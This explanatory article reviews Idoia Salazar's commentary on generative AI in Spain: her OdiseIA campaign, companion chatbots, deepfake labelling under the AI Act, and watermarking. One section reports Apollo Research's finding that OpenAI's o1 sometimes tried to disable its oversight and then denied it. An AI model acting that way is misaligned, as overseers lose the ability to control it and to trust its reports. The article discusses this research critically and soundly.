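# Idoia Salazar's media commentary on ChatGPT and generative AI in Spain

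## Who Idoia Salazar is and where she comments on AI

Idoia Salazar is a Spanish professor at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid and the president of OdiseIA, the Observatory of the Social and Ethical Impact of Artificial Intelligence. She trained as a journalist, and her academic field is the ethics and regulation of AI. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Spanish journalists have often asked her to explain what the technology means for the public.

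Salazar came to AI through the news business. According to ESMH's *Scientist*, a profile from the European Parliament's science and media hub, she holds a doctorate in journalism and was project coordinator and head of research and development at Prisa Digital, the online arm of the group behind the newspaper El País and the radio network Cadena SER. At CEU San Pablo, she teaches in the School of Communication and leads SIMPAIR, a research group on the social impact of AI and robotics. The group focuses mainly on a multicultural approach to AI ethics, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. She was a founding member of the Springer journal *AI and Ethics*, according to madri+d's *Idoia Salazar García*.

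She has written four books. One is about the parts of the internet that search engines miss, and another is about robots. The other two are *The Algorithm and I*, a guide to living alongside "artificial beings", and *The Myth of the Algorithm*, which she wrote with Richard Benjamins, according to Global CIO Forum's *Dr. Idoia Salazar*. LAPIPA_Studios' *Idoia Salazar · President & Founder at OdiseIA* (2022), a podcast from June 2022, lists all four titles in its description. Three years later, DES's *Idoia Salazar*, the speaker page of a technology trade fair in Málaga, still put the number at four. She therefore seems to have published no new book in the first two and a half years of ChatGPT, so her views on it have to be found in interviews and short articles.

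Salazar usually speaks through OdiseIA, whose purpose is to study AI's effects on society and press for its ethical use. The World Economic Forum's *Idoia Ana Salazar Garcia* lists her as its founder, while Sales (2023), in *Desafíos y oportunidades de la IA*, calls her a co-founder. She is the spokesperson for OdiseIA4Human, a campaign the organization launched in October 2026. OdiseIA (2026) described the campaign's goal as an alliance between people and AI based on ethics, responsibility, human oversight and values included from the design stage.

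The observatory, OdiseIA, also has ties to the Spanish state. It bids for public contracts, and some of its people hold public office. In April 2026 La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, published biographies of the members of a public body on AI. One member is Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, the head of Spain's data protection agency. His biography also lists him as OdiseIA's current coordinator for regulation. Salazar is not listed as a member of the body.

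### ChatGPT and the demand for people who could explain it

Generative AI systems learn from large collections of examples and produce new text, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 brought the technology to the general public. ChatGPT is a conversational program built on a large language model. Given the words so far, the model computes which words are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Researchers at Universidad de Jaén illustrate this with a question about the most typical sandwich in Madrid, which the model will answer with fried squid because that is the most predictable reply. The predictable reply is usually correct, but wrong answers are just as fluent, which is a large part of why the public needed an explanation.

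The same researchers point out that such models had existed for some time before 2022. The change was in who could use them. If specialists did not foresee the boom, newsrooms had little chance of doing so. Ramón López de Mántaras, a pioneer of AI research in Spain, told Sales that generative AI had looked interesting in its early days, but not likely to grow so quickly or attract the big technology companies as it did.

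Journalists had a second reason to care, because the program did work similar to theirs. The Association of European Journalists in Spain (Asociación de Periodistas Europeos) devoted its twentieth national conference on journalism, held in Madrid on 20 November 2023, to the subject and published the proceedings as *La inteligencia artificial y su impacto en el periodismo* (2024). Also in November 2023, Sales explained that *TELOS*, the magazine of the Telefónica Foundation, was putting questions to experts to counter disinformation and myths about AI with answers that people could follow.

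Salazar suited reporters looking for comment on AI. She had a doctorate, books and an observatory with "social and ethical impact" in its title, and she had worked in the media herself. Reporters mostly wanted to know about the consequences of language models, which engineers are not necessarily better qualified to discuss, though it is fair to question whether a journalist is the right person to explain the models themselves.

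### Appearances from 2022 to 2026

Before ChatGPT, this was a subject for enthusiasts. LAPIPA_Studios presented Salazar as a specialist in AI ethics and legislation in a 43-minute podcast on 20 June 2022. The podcast's description covers her posts and books but doesn't mention generative AI.

*Inteligencia artificial*, a magazine issue by Fernández Fernández, Benjamins and colleagues, includes a short signed piece by Salazar on whether a robot could be capable of love. The piece shares one page with another article. The issue credits GPT-4 with help on the editorial, so it was published in March 2023 or later.

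In November 2023, *TELOS* published a questionnaire in which Sales asked six specialists where AI stands and where it is going, what ethical challenges it raises, and what it does to privacy. Salazar predicted that generative AI would increase greatly at every level and bring a social revolution that people would have to learn to cope with. A few pages earlier, López de Mántaras said that he was more pessimistic than optimistic for the first time in his life, and that generative AI was of practically no use to science. That last claim has held up badly since. The format gave the two no chance to respond to each other.

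Salazar wrote a four-page article on the search for an ethical AI for Innovaspain's *Anuario de la Innovación en España*, a yearbook with a special issue on AI. The article covers bias, liability and the case for regulation. It refers to August 2024 as past, so it dates from late 2024 at the earliest. The other contributors include the secretary of state for AI, the president of Spain's national research council and the head of IBM in Spain, so by then she was appearing alongside officials and executives as well as researchers.

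On 10 June 2025 she had a twenty-minute slot at the Málaga fair on what companies need to know about regulation, data protection and ethics. DES's page *Idoia Salazar* lists her on the programme again for the edition of 9–11 June 2026.

On 20 September 2026, EFE, Spain's national news agency, distributed an interview with Salazar that the regional paper Diario de León published as *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA* ("humanity will disappear, but only if it fails to make use of AI") (Casado, 2026). On 4 December, EFE's equality site published another interview with her by the same reporter, Raúl Casado, about machines that simulate affection, titled *Idoia Salazar, directora del Observatorio de la IA* (Baena, 2026).

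That is far from advice on data protection, probably more because the questions changed than because her interests did. On the day of the September interview, EFE also published *La inteligencia artificial "se nos va de las manos"* (Mayo, 2026), in which four other scientists considered whether AI might really extinguish humanity. The agency was covering a theme, and Salazar was one of the people it called. She had already written about affection, in a part-page piece for the magazine on robots and love.

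### What kind of record this is

Most of her commentary consists of short answers to questions. The yearbook article is the only substantial text here that she wrote and signed herself. In the rest, someone else chose the questions, cut the replies and wrote the headline, and there are small errors. The headline that Baena published gives her title as "director" of the "AI Observatory", when she is its president, and the photo caption misspells OdiseIA as "Odisea". These errors are minor, but they suggest caution with anything that depends on her exact wording. The September headline, for example, has no quotation marks, so the sentence may be hers or may be an editor's summary of something longer and milder.

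A single interview with the news agency EFE can run in many newspapers under different headlines and look like many interviews.

An interview on the public broadcaster RTVE, or on Cadena SER, Onda Cero or COPE, may reach far more people than a foundation's magazine but may leave only an audio file or no record at all. The chronology above includes no broadcast interviews from these four outlets and nothing from El País, El Mundo, ABC, Europa Press or The Conversation. It also has few entries for 2024 and 2025. It is therefore not a count of how often Salazar has spoken, and she may have discussed subjects that do not appear in it.

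### Roles that bear on how to read her

Biographies of Salazar list many posts, and they go out of date. The most important post is her work with the Spanish government on its AI regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies test AI systems against legal requirements before or while these take effect. The requirements came from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI, whose duties take effect in stages. On 3 April 2025, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced the twelve high-risk systems that would take part. Eleven finished, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), and the government closed the programme on 12 June 2026. Salazar's speaker biography for the Málaga fair, which ended one day earlier, still listed her as "currently working" on it.

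| Role | Latest dated evidence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President of OdiseIA | Baena, December 2026 | Current |
| President and CEO of OdiseIA4Good, the campaign's other sponsor | OdiseIA, October 2026 | Current |
| World Economic Forum expert team; UNESCO's Women4Ethical AI | DES, June 2026 | Probably current |
| Work on the regulatory sandbox | DES, June 2026 | First sandbox over; more to come |
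| Director of a public university chair, "Generative AI: Challenges and Risks" | DES, June 2025 | Unconfirmed since |
| Co-founder and co-CEO of Raight.ai | DES, June 2025 | Unconfirmed since |

Her exact role in the sandbox is unclear. The ministry gave diplomas to the experts who had accompanied the companies, but its statement names none of them. MIT Sloan Management Review gives the most specific description, saying she worked on the sandbox's "configuration and development", meaning its design as well as its running.

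BOE's *Anuncio de formalización de contratos* (2023), a notice in Spain's official gazette, records that a joint venture of the consultancy Deloitte and OdiseIA won the contract for a national AI seal, a certification scheme, on 20 July 2023. Its bid was €1,644,628, about €207,000 below the only rival bid, and European Union funds covered part of the cost. The notice does not show how the two partners divided the sum. Four months later, *TELOS* accurately introduced Salazar as a journalist, researcher, professor and president of OdiseIA, but did not tell readers of her remarks on companies adopting ethical standards that OdiseIA had a contract to develop a certificate for AI.

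Raight.ai raises the same issue in a more commercial form. *RAIGHT AI* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of IRCAI, a UNESCO-backed research centre in Slovenia, describes a platform that helps organisations identify, assess and reduce the risks of their AI systems and comply with the AI Act. The entry lists funding, customers and public exposure under "needs". Salazar was co-CEO in June 2025. Her June 2026 biography omits the company, but it also omits her professorship and her books, so the most likely explanation is that the biography was shortened.

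It is unclear how much this should count against her. On a panel for MIT Sloan Management Review, she disagreed that organisations were expanding their risk management fast enough to deal with AI. She cited missing standards, a shortage of people who understand both AI and risk, and a habit of underestimating the problem. She may well be right, but the same argument would help sell a risk management platform. Her answer is undated, so she may have given it before the company existed.

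The same work gives her knowledge that most commentators lack, since few of them have helped turn the AI Act into something a company can follow. Her advice calls for more caution when it coincides with her interests. She told Sales that for companies, not using AI "is not an option", but a business that sells help with responsible AI has no customers among firms that don't use AI.

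## Whether AI is a threat, an ally or a companion

Between 2023 and 2026, Salazar's case for using AI expanded from companies to the survival of humanity. She told Sales in November 2023 that more and more companies were betting on AI because not using it was not an option. In September 2026 she gave EFE an interview, which Casado published under a headline about humanity disappearing if it fails to use AI. Two weeks later, OdiseIA launched a campaign on the premise that using AI is no longer optional for anyone.

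### Why companies, and then everyone, must use AI

The claim about companies is mostly about competition. If a firm's rivals work faster with AI, the firm has to follow or lose customers, whatever its managers think of the technology. Justo Hidalgo, head of AI at the Spanish digital business association Adigital, made the same argument for whole economies in the 2023 magazine issue by Fernández Fernández and colleagues. He cited a forecast that AI would raise world GDP by up to 14% by 2030, and called missing out on that growth a great risk for the European Union.

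Companies may have to adopt AI even if gains of that size never arrive. Competition can push every firm to buy a tool that makes none of them much richer, as often happens with advertising. In that case, "not an option" describes the pressure on companies but is little evidence of whether AI benefits them.

The conclusion about human survival in Casado's headline depends on several further claims. The summary under the headline includes one of them, that the world cannot face global problems such as climate change or health crises without the best technologies. The conclusion also requires assuming that these problems could wipe out humanity, that AI is one of the technologies people cannot do without, and that using it creates no danger of similar size.

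The part about extinction is the weakest. Climate change does enormous damage, but mainstream climate science does not forecast that it will kill everyone. A pandemic is a more plausible cause of extinction, especially an engineered one, but AI might help the attacker as well as the doctors. The headline makes more sense as a reply to the extinction warnings that Mayo covered the same day.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people need AI, which looks strongest in medicine. Ignacio H. Medrano, a neurologist who founded the health data company Savana, wrote in the 2023 magazine that AI-assisted mammography and colonoscopy had already entered clinical guidelines, and that not using AI was already malpractice in some places. Medrano sells medical AI, but later evidence supports him on mammography. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomized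 trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists working with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms.

Refusing to use a tool like that leads to deaths. The claim that health crises cannot be faced without AI is much stronger, and recent history makes it harder to defend. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, two years before ChatGPT existed.

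Another problem with the word "use" is that AI systems differ. The mammography system reads X-ray images and does not chat, write code or act on anyone's behalf, so a person can want one in every hospital and still want OpenAI to slow down. The best-known call for a slowdown, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, asked for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would not have stopped any mammograms. Salazar's argument therefore works well against the few people who reject AI altogether, but much less well against people who object to particular systems or to the speed at which companies build them.

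### López de Mántaras's doubts, three years on

In the feature by Sales that also included Salazar's forecast of exponential advance, Ramón López de Mántaras argued that generative AI was scientifically almost useless and brought general AI no closer. He also said he could not see clearly who was benefiting from it in practice.

Salazar was right about growth, but López de Mántaras's forecast about science has failed, at least as most readers would have understood it. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. A contest for school pupils is not research, but a technology that can write proofs at that level has some use in science.

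He is interested in the scientific question of whether a machine can truly understand the world, and he thought generative systems brought nobody closer to an answer. That objection can stand even when the models succeed, since people can still argue about whether a model that proves a theorem understood anything. His related claim that these pretrained systems were not becoming more general has held up less well, because the same models now prove theorems, write software and carry out long tasks with little help.

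His question about who gains is still a good one. AI may speed up the thinking in research but not the laboratory work, in which case scientists would mainly gain a longer list of untested ideas. He also pointed out that people in countries such as the Philippines and Pakistan already spend hours a day cleaning up the output of language models for about €0.50 an hour, and sometimes for nothing. He took this as evidence that AI is "neither so intelligent nor so artificial".

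Jordi Torres, a computing professor at the Universidad Politécnica de Cataluña, made the least definite forecast in the feature, and it may have been the most accurate. He thought that AI systems had skills without comprehension and that developers could not keep up the growth in computing resources for much longer. But he added that the pace of progress could surprise people again, which it did.

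### OdiseIA4Human and the idea of human–human alignment

On 5 October 2026, OdiseIA (2026) and its sister organisation OdiseIA4Good announced OdiseIA4Human, an international campaign to move "from alarm to action" on the dangers of AI. They promised less paralysing fear and more shared responsibility. Salazar granted that people had talked about AI's risks for years "with good reason", but said that society now had to agree on the future it wants.

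That concession is new in tone. Fundación Pablo VI's *La revolución de los robots*, which introduces one of her earlier books, describes the fear of intelligent machines as understandable but often based more on prejudice than on facts. The wording is the foundation's, not hers. Still, a campaign that starts from well-founded fears has a harder job than a book meant to dispel prejudices.

It is also unclear whom fear has paralysed, since OdiseIA opens the announcement by stating that AI is already part of how people live, work, learn and relate to one another. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026) covers a briefing that took a more useful approach two weeks earlier. SMC Spain, a service that puts journalists in touch with scientists, asked three Spanish AI specialists what evidence lies behind the warnings of extinction, and whether they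 are a marketing campaign. People should act on the fear if the evidence is good and ignore it if companies are using it to sell their products, but a general call for less fear does not help them tell which is the case.

Part of the campaign concerns what OdiseIA calls human–human alignment. AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting a system to do what people intend. OdiseIA argues that people first need to make progress on agreeing which values to protect, what limits to set and what future to build. Salazar made a similar point in 2023, when she told Sales that the ethical challenges of AI are the same as those of human ethics.

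Richard Benjamins, Salazar's co-author and a co-founder of OdiseIA, gave the best defence of the idea before it had a name. In his article for the issue by Fernández Fernández and colleagues, he argued that an AI system has no intentions of its own, so its effects depend on the people and organisations that use it. Large companies own the technology and instruct it to make money, which is lawful but can cause harm that nobody planned. When somebody uses AI maliciously, people are again the cause of the damage. If Benjamins is right, making AI more obedient is not enough, because an obedient system will also follow bad instructions, and somebody still has to decide what the instructions should be.

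How would people reach such an agreement? The campaign has four parts:

- a report on AI and work from 2027 to 2030, with a look ahead to 2035;
- a competition to invent professions that combine human and AI abilities, which builds on prizes backed by Deloitte and a chair at Salazar's university;
- a summit on 23 February 2027;
- an open international community.

These may all be worth doing, but two are about jobs, and OdiseIA doesn't describe a procedure for settling disputes about values in any of them.

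There may already be enough agreement on general principles. José Luis Fernández Fernández, a business ethicist at the Universidad Pontificia Comillas, wrote in the 2023 magazine that there was already a very significant convergence on the values that should guide AI. He listed preventing harm, respecting autonomy, fairness and explainability. Almost everyone will accept these principles, but disagreements start when fairness makes a product more expensive or preventing harm delays its release by a year. A summit can easily produce a declaration that doesn't address either problem.

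Researchers who worry about misalignment have a different objection, which is that a system may act against the people who run it even when those people agree about everything that matters. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, looked for such behaviour and published their results in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024). In their tests, OpenAI's model o1 sometimes tried to deactivate its oversight and mostly denied its actions when the researchers questioned it. They had staged the situation and told the model to put its goal first, so the tests show what such a system can do rather than what it usually does.

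Knowing that a model should leave its oversight alone does not require resolving a conflict of values. The researchers had not told the model to touch its oversight, which weakens any argument Benjamins might make that their instruction was to blame. His point about intentions does not help much either, because a monitor is just as disabled when the model that disabled it had no intentions in the human sense. Benjamins was careful to write that nobody could say with scientific certainty whether AI was heading for disaster, and that his doubts about human-like abilities emerging in large models were only an opinion.

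Salazar's closest thing to a reply came before these tests. In 2023 she told Sales that AI can act autonomously and therefore needs technical safeguards as well as human oversight, and OdiseIA now asks for oversight and human values from the design stage. That is sensible, and it shows that she does not think agreement among people is enough. But o1 sometimes tried to switch off oversight, so she would need to explain how to oversee a system that interferes with its overseers. The main difficulty is that OdiseIA's slogan puts the human side first. People have argued about values for thousands of years, and the engineers trying to stop models from disabling monitors cannot wait for them to finish. Both kinds of work can go on at once, and OdiseIA might well accept that, since it asks only that people make progress first.

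### "No AI loves you; it only calculates you"

On AI as a companion, Salazar warned in an interview published on 4 December that AI models can simulate empathy and affection, and that people should not confuse their responses with emotions (Baena, 2026). The interview's title, *Ninguna IA te quiere; solo te calcula* ("No AI loves you; it only calculates you"), is presented in the headline as her own words.

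Salazar had been writing about this subject since 2023, when she asked in the issue by Fernández Fernández and colleagues whether a robot could be capable of love. Her short column discusses the robot child in Spielberg's film *A.I.* and Akihiko Kondo, a Japanese man who married Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer who appeared as a hologram in a glass case. Salazar wrote that Miku "understands, listens and never lets you down". The wedding cost more than €17,000, and the company that owned the character issued a certificate stating that the couple had married "beyond dimensions".

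Salazar says in both texts that a machine can show affection without having any, but she sounds more certain in the later one. In 2023 she wrote that AI had no feelings "at least for now", and that it was hard to predict whether researchers would ever succeed in giving it some. The 2026 line has no "for now", and she seems unlikely to write today that Miku "understands". Some of the difference is surely because one text is a column and the other a headline. But AI systems have become far better at conversation since 2023, and a reader might have expected her to become less certain.

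Her practical advice does not depend on the answer. Developers train a chatbot on human writing, which is full of tenderness, then adjust it to give replies that users like. It will produce warm sentences whether or not it feels anything, so the warmth is poor evidence of feeling. Benjamins made the same point about reasoning and consciousness in 2023, arguing that a system can display a quality without having it. Salazar also argued in her column that society would need rules for living with AI whether or not machines ever came to feel anything, which is probably easier to defend.

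Simulated affection can comfort people, whether or not it also harms them. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Much of the effect came from feeling heard. Anyone who wants to tell a lonely person that the chatbot only calculates should be able to account for this relief, which is real even if the affection is simulated.

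Those effects were short-term, over a week at most. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people, whichever version they used.

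This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because the researchers chose the voice and the topic but the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. The results of the randomized comparisons were milder and rather odd. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than free conversation did, but tended to make them less dependent. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence.

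A newer and larger set of trials addresses Salazar's warning more directly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (December 2025), Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model internally to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user, and tested the versions on 3,532 people. Users liked the moderately relationship-seeking versions most and became most attached to them. A month of use had no discernible benefit for users' psychological or social health. People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions also came to see the AI more as a friend and less as a tool.

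That last result supports Salazar's view of the danger but counts against her remedy. People do make the confusion she describes, but the developer's settings contribute to it, so warning users does not address the main cause. *Del "turismo relacional" a los chatbots complacientes* (López, 2026) presents a book by the journalist Andrea Proenza that places responsibility with the developers. Proenza argues that the decisions of the people behind the large technology companies now mediate personal relationships. On that view, an AI "only calculates you" because somebody at a company decided what it should calculate and for whose benefit.

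Others start with the causes of loneliness. *Cuidados, afectos y máquinas. Cuando mi pareja es una Inteligencia Artificial*, by Ausín and Lorca, traces it to growing individualism, weaker family and social support, and a crisis in care. Hundreds of apps are now advertised as the solution. If those are the causes, someone who takes Salazar's advice and closes the app understands machines better but is still just as lonely.

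Affection may not be the main way people come to depend on AI. Ariel, the publisher of Salazar's *Ya están aquí* (2026), describes her new book, dated 18 November, as a guide to assistants that act for their users. The publisher imagines a morning on which the assistant has rearranged the diary, answered messages and prepared some decisions before its owner wakes up, and warns that convenience can lead to dependence. Such an assistant never has to say anything affectionate, and users who know it doesn't love them may still be unable to get through an ordinary day without it. The finding on impersonal conversation in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gives this worry some support.

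## Disinformation, deepfakes and journalism

When an AI assistant answers messages for its owner, the recipients are left unsure who wrote them. Salazar addressed this problem in November 2023, when she told Sales in *TELOS* that generative AI needs transparency so that people can see when a machine, rather than a person, produced an output. That sentence seems to be her clearest published statement on false content. EFE's 2026 interviews with her ran under headlines about survival and affection, and she appears not to have commented in print on either of the Spanish deepfake cases discussed below.

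The European Commission had already included a duty to disclose deepfakes in its first draft of the AI Act in 2021. In the same answer, Salazar urged companies to adopt ethical criteria early because the regulation would contain similar ones.

There is a good case for disclosing when content is AI-generated. Gonzalo (2024) recalls in *Cuánto puede impactar la IA en la desinformación* that people at first thought they could spot an AI image by looking at the fingers, but that soon stopped being enough. ElHuffPost's *El mayor experto del mundo en detectar falsificaciones* (2026) reported that Hany Farid, a leading specialist in forged images, no longer trusts his own eyes. If looking doesn't work for him, it won't work for a voter with a phone, so the information has to come from whoever made the file. Disclosure also requires little of the state, since nobody has to rule on whether a video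 is true, only on whether a machine made it.

### How a file can show that a machine made it

A visible label is a word or symbol on or next to the picture. Anyone can read it or crop it out.

The main standard for storing provenance data inside a file is C2PA, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed. The program that makes an image attaches a record of its origin and edits, adds a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs the package with a cryptographic key. If somebody later alters the image, the fingerprint no longer matches. But a copy has no record if it is a screenshot or if a platform stripped the data during upload.

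A watermark is part of the content, so it survives some of this. In an image, it consists of pixel changes too small for a person to see but which a detector can find. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method for text. Before the model picks each word, the program uses the previous word to split the vocabulary at random into a green part and a red part, then makes the green words somewhat more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can redo the splits and count the green words.

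If the two parts are equal, about half the words in ordinary text will be green. For a text of T words, G of them green, the test is z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4). A 200-word text with 150 green words gives a z of about 7, which chance would produce less than once in a billion texts. A 20-word text with 15 green words has the same proportion, but chance produces at least that many about one time in fifty. The method therefore works much better on essays than on social media posts, where disinformation spreads.

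Watermarking also depends on the writer's cooperation. Someone who wants to deceive can ask a second model to rephrase the text, or run a downloadable model and delete the code that adds the watermark. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Watermarking mostly catches honest or careless people, though careless people may well account for a large share of the fakes in circulation.

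A politician caught on a genuine recording can also claim that AI made it, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. García-Marín, Noain-Sánchez and Salvat-Martinrey consider this effect, among others, in *Deepfakes y Fact-Checking*, a study based on interviews with 16 fact-checkers and experts in Spain. AI labels could even increase the dividend, because somebody can add one to a real video to discredit it.

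### Article 50 and the Spanish draft law

Article 50 of the AI Act makes Salazar's point a legal duty for two groups. Companies that build AI generators must make their output machine-readable and detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though a discreet notice is enough for satire and fiction. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

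The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. On that timetable, the duty that matters most for detection is only days old, so it is too early to know how well companies are complying.

On 11 March 2025 Spain's cabinet approved a draft law that would make failing to label a deepfake a serious offence, with fines of €500,000 to €7.5 million or 1% to 2% of worldwide turnover. The €35 million figure in many news reports is the maximum fine for practices that the AI Act bans outright. The draft still had to return to the cabinet and pass through parliament. Spain held a general election on 29 November 2026, and unfinished bills lapse when parliament is dissolved for an election. If the draft had not become law by then,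 it has to start again.

The European duties apply in Spain either way, but somebody has to enforce them, and a fine is useful only if the authorities can find the defendant.

### An election clip and the girls of Almendralejo

The disclosure rule best fits cases like the first, in which the publisher was a large organisation with lawyers and a known address. In late October 2026 the Partido Popular, Spain's main conservative party, posted an AI-made clip of about half a minute on its social networks. According to Moliner Brau (2026), in *Fabricar la dona*, the clip showed a woman's face and used a voice like hers to speak a sentence she had never said. A clear notice on the video would have told viewers that the words were not hers.

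A label might not have repaired much else. Moliner Brau treats the clip as a matter of gender violence as well as electoral deception, and a label doesn't give a woman back control of her image. It may not have changed the politics either, since supporters who enjoy seeing an opponent look foolish can still enjoy a labelled clip. Magallon (2025), in *De los memes a los 'deepfakes'*, argues that whether shared content is false now matters less than whether it can reinforce a story people already believe.

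Disclosure of AI use would have been almost useless in Almendralejo, a town of 35,000 in Extremadura. In September 2023, local girls found that AI-made nude images of them were circulating. Euronews (2023) reported that teenagers had taken ordinary photographs from the girls' Instagram accounts, altered them with an AI app and shared the results in WhatsApp groups. Police had received 11 complaints by 19 September, all from minors. The Star's *Spain probes AI generated fake nudes of minors* (2023) also included one mother's account of an attempt to blackmail her daughter with the pictures.

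A large label on every image wouldn't have spared the girls humiliation, because the humiliation didn't depend on anyone being deceived. The girls knew the pictures were fake, and presumably so did the boys who made them. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes wouldn't have applied to the boys anyway, because it excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

Ordinary law did apply to them. In 2024 a juvenile court in Badajoz gave 15 minors a year's probation for offences involving child abuse images and the girls' moral integrity. In 2025 the data protection agency fined one person €2,000 for spreading an image. The deal European negotiators reached in May 2026 also includes a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A ban makes much more sense than a label for this kind of harm.

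In a February 2026 report, La Moncloa cited a European Commission estimate that 98% of deepfakes are pornographic and that their total number had grown sixteenfold since 2023, to 8 million in 2025. It also reported that one in five young people in Spain said in a survey that someone had spread AI-manipulated nude images of them while they were minors.

The report also states that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated more than 3 million nude photographs in 11 days. The figure matches an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, but that estimate covered all sexualised images, including those of people in underwear or swimwear.

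### What labels do to belief

One clear advantage of disclosure over fact-checking is that a label can arrive with the file, so people see it from the first viewing. *El peligro de los bulos masivos con IA* (Lázaro, 2026) covers a radio interview in which a deepfake specialist said that denials usually come too late. The article ran under a headline that there was nothing left to do. Researchers have tested whether labels change what people believe, and the results are not encouraging.

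For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

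That is less irrational than it sounds, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, and the messages were not lies. Labels did affect belief in news headlines, but not usefully. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. The label "false" lowered ratings about three times as much. Readers assumed that AI had done all the work.

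So an honest newspaper loses some credibility by labelling its work, which a deceiver avoids by leaving the label off. Readers who get used to labels may also come to trust whatever lacks one, or they may come to distrust everything. In an interview with Arrilucea (2026), *Hannes Cools, experto en inteligencia artificial*, the AI expert Hannes Cools warned that people may stop believing anything.

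Labels should help most with video, because a recording persuades people when they take it as evidence that something happened. Clark and Lewandowsky tested the effect of warnings in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026). In three experiments with 673 participants in total, they showed people a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and gave some of them a specific warning that the video was fake. The warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it. Even participants who believed the warning relied on the confession when they judged guilt.

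This weakens the case for Salazar's remedy. She wanted people to know that a machine had made the output, and in this case they did know. Disclosure is still worth having because it reduces the effect and because journalists and courts need to know where a file came from, but it can't be the main defence.

### Courts without video, voters without opinions

In the same issue of *TELOS*, Ramón López de Mántaras told Sales that a court would one day be unable to use a video of a person caught committing a crime, because nobody would be able to tell whether it was real. He thought this could destroy social coexistence and even democracy, and he found it hard to see a solution as long as generative AI continued.

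He is right about a video with no history. But courts have long dealt with evidence that is easy to forge, and they don't usually accept a document just because it looks genuine. In 2015 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that judges should treat printouts of online conversations with great caution, since anyone can fake them. If the other side disputes a printout, whoever relies on it has to prove where it came from, which may require an expert report. Judges can treat video the same way, by asking who recorded it, on what device, and who has had the file since.

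That works for a shop's security camera but much less well for an anonymous clip of police violence, where the person filming may have good reasons to stay unknown. It therefore disadvantages people with no institution behind them. Cameras that sign their photographs could help, but in 2025 Nikon had to revoke its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. López de Mántaras probably overstated the loss to courts, but his pessimism looks better founded outside them, where people share videos without having an expert check them.

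Carme Artigas was Spain's secretary of state for AI from 2020 to 2023, took part in the negotiations on the AI Act and later co-chaired the United Nations' advisory body on AI. In an October 2026 interview, published by Esteban García (2026) as *Carme Artigas*, she focused instead on the freedom to form one's own opinion, which she argued is the great right under threat from AI.

If she is right, labelling everything correctly would not remove the main danger. A system can influence people's opinions without showing them a fake, by choosing what to show, which arguments to give and which to leave out. Hackenburg and colleagues measured part of this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and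 instructions about how to argue raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also tended to make them less accurate.

As with companion chatbots, the developer chooses a setting that the user can't see, though not all persuasion is manipulation. Artigas favors public rules. She pointed out that Europe regulates energy companies even though it depends on them, and thinks it can do the same with AI companies. Salazar also wants regulation, so they may not disagree much. But Salazar's sentence on transparency is about who produced an output, while Artigas is also concerned with whose interests it serves.

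### Journalists and the machine

Salazar's main text on newsrooms, *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), predates ChatGPT by four years. It begins with a magnitude 4.4 earthquake that shook Los Angeles on 17 March 2014. Three minutes later the *Los Angeles Times* had a story about it, generated by an algorithm that the programmer Ken Schwencke had created. Salazar concluded that a new journalism was coming, built on direct collaboration between humans and machines, and that journalists would have to redefine themselves to fit it.

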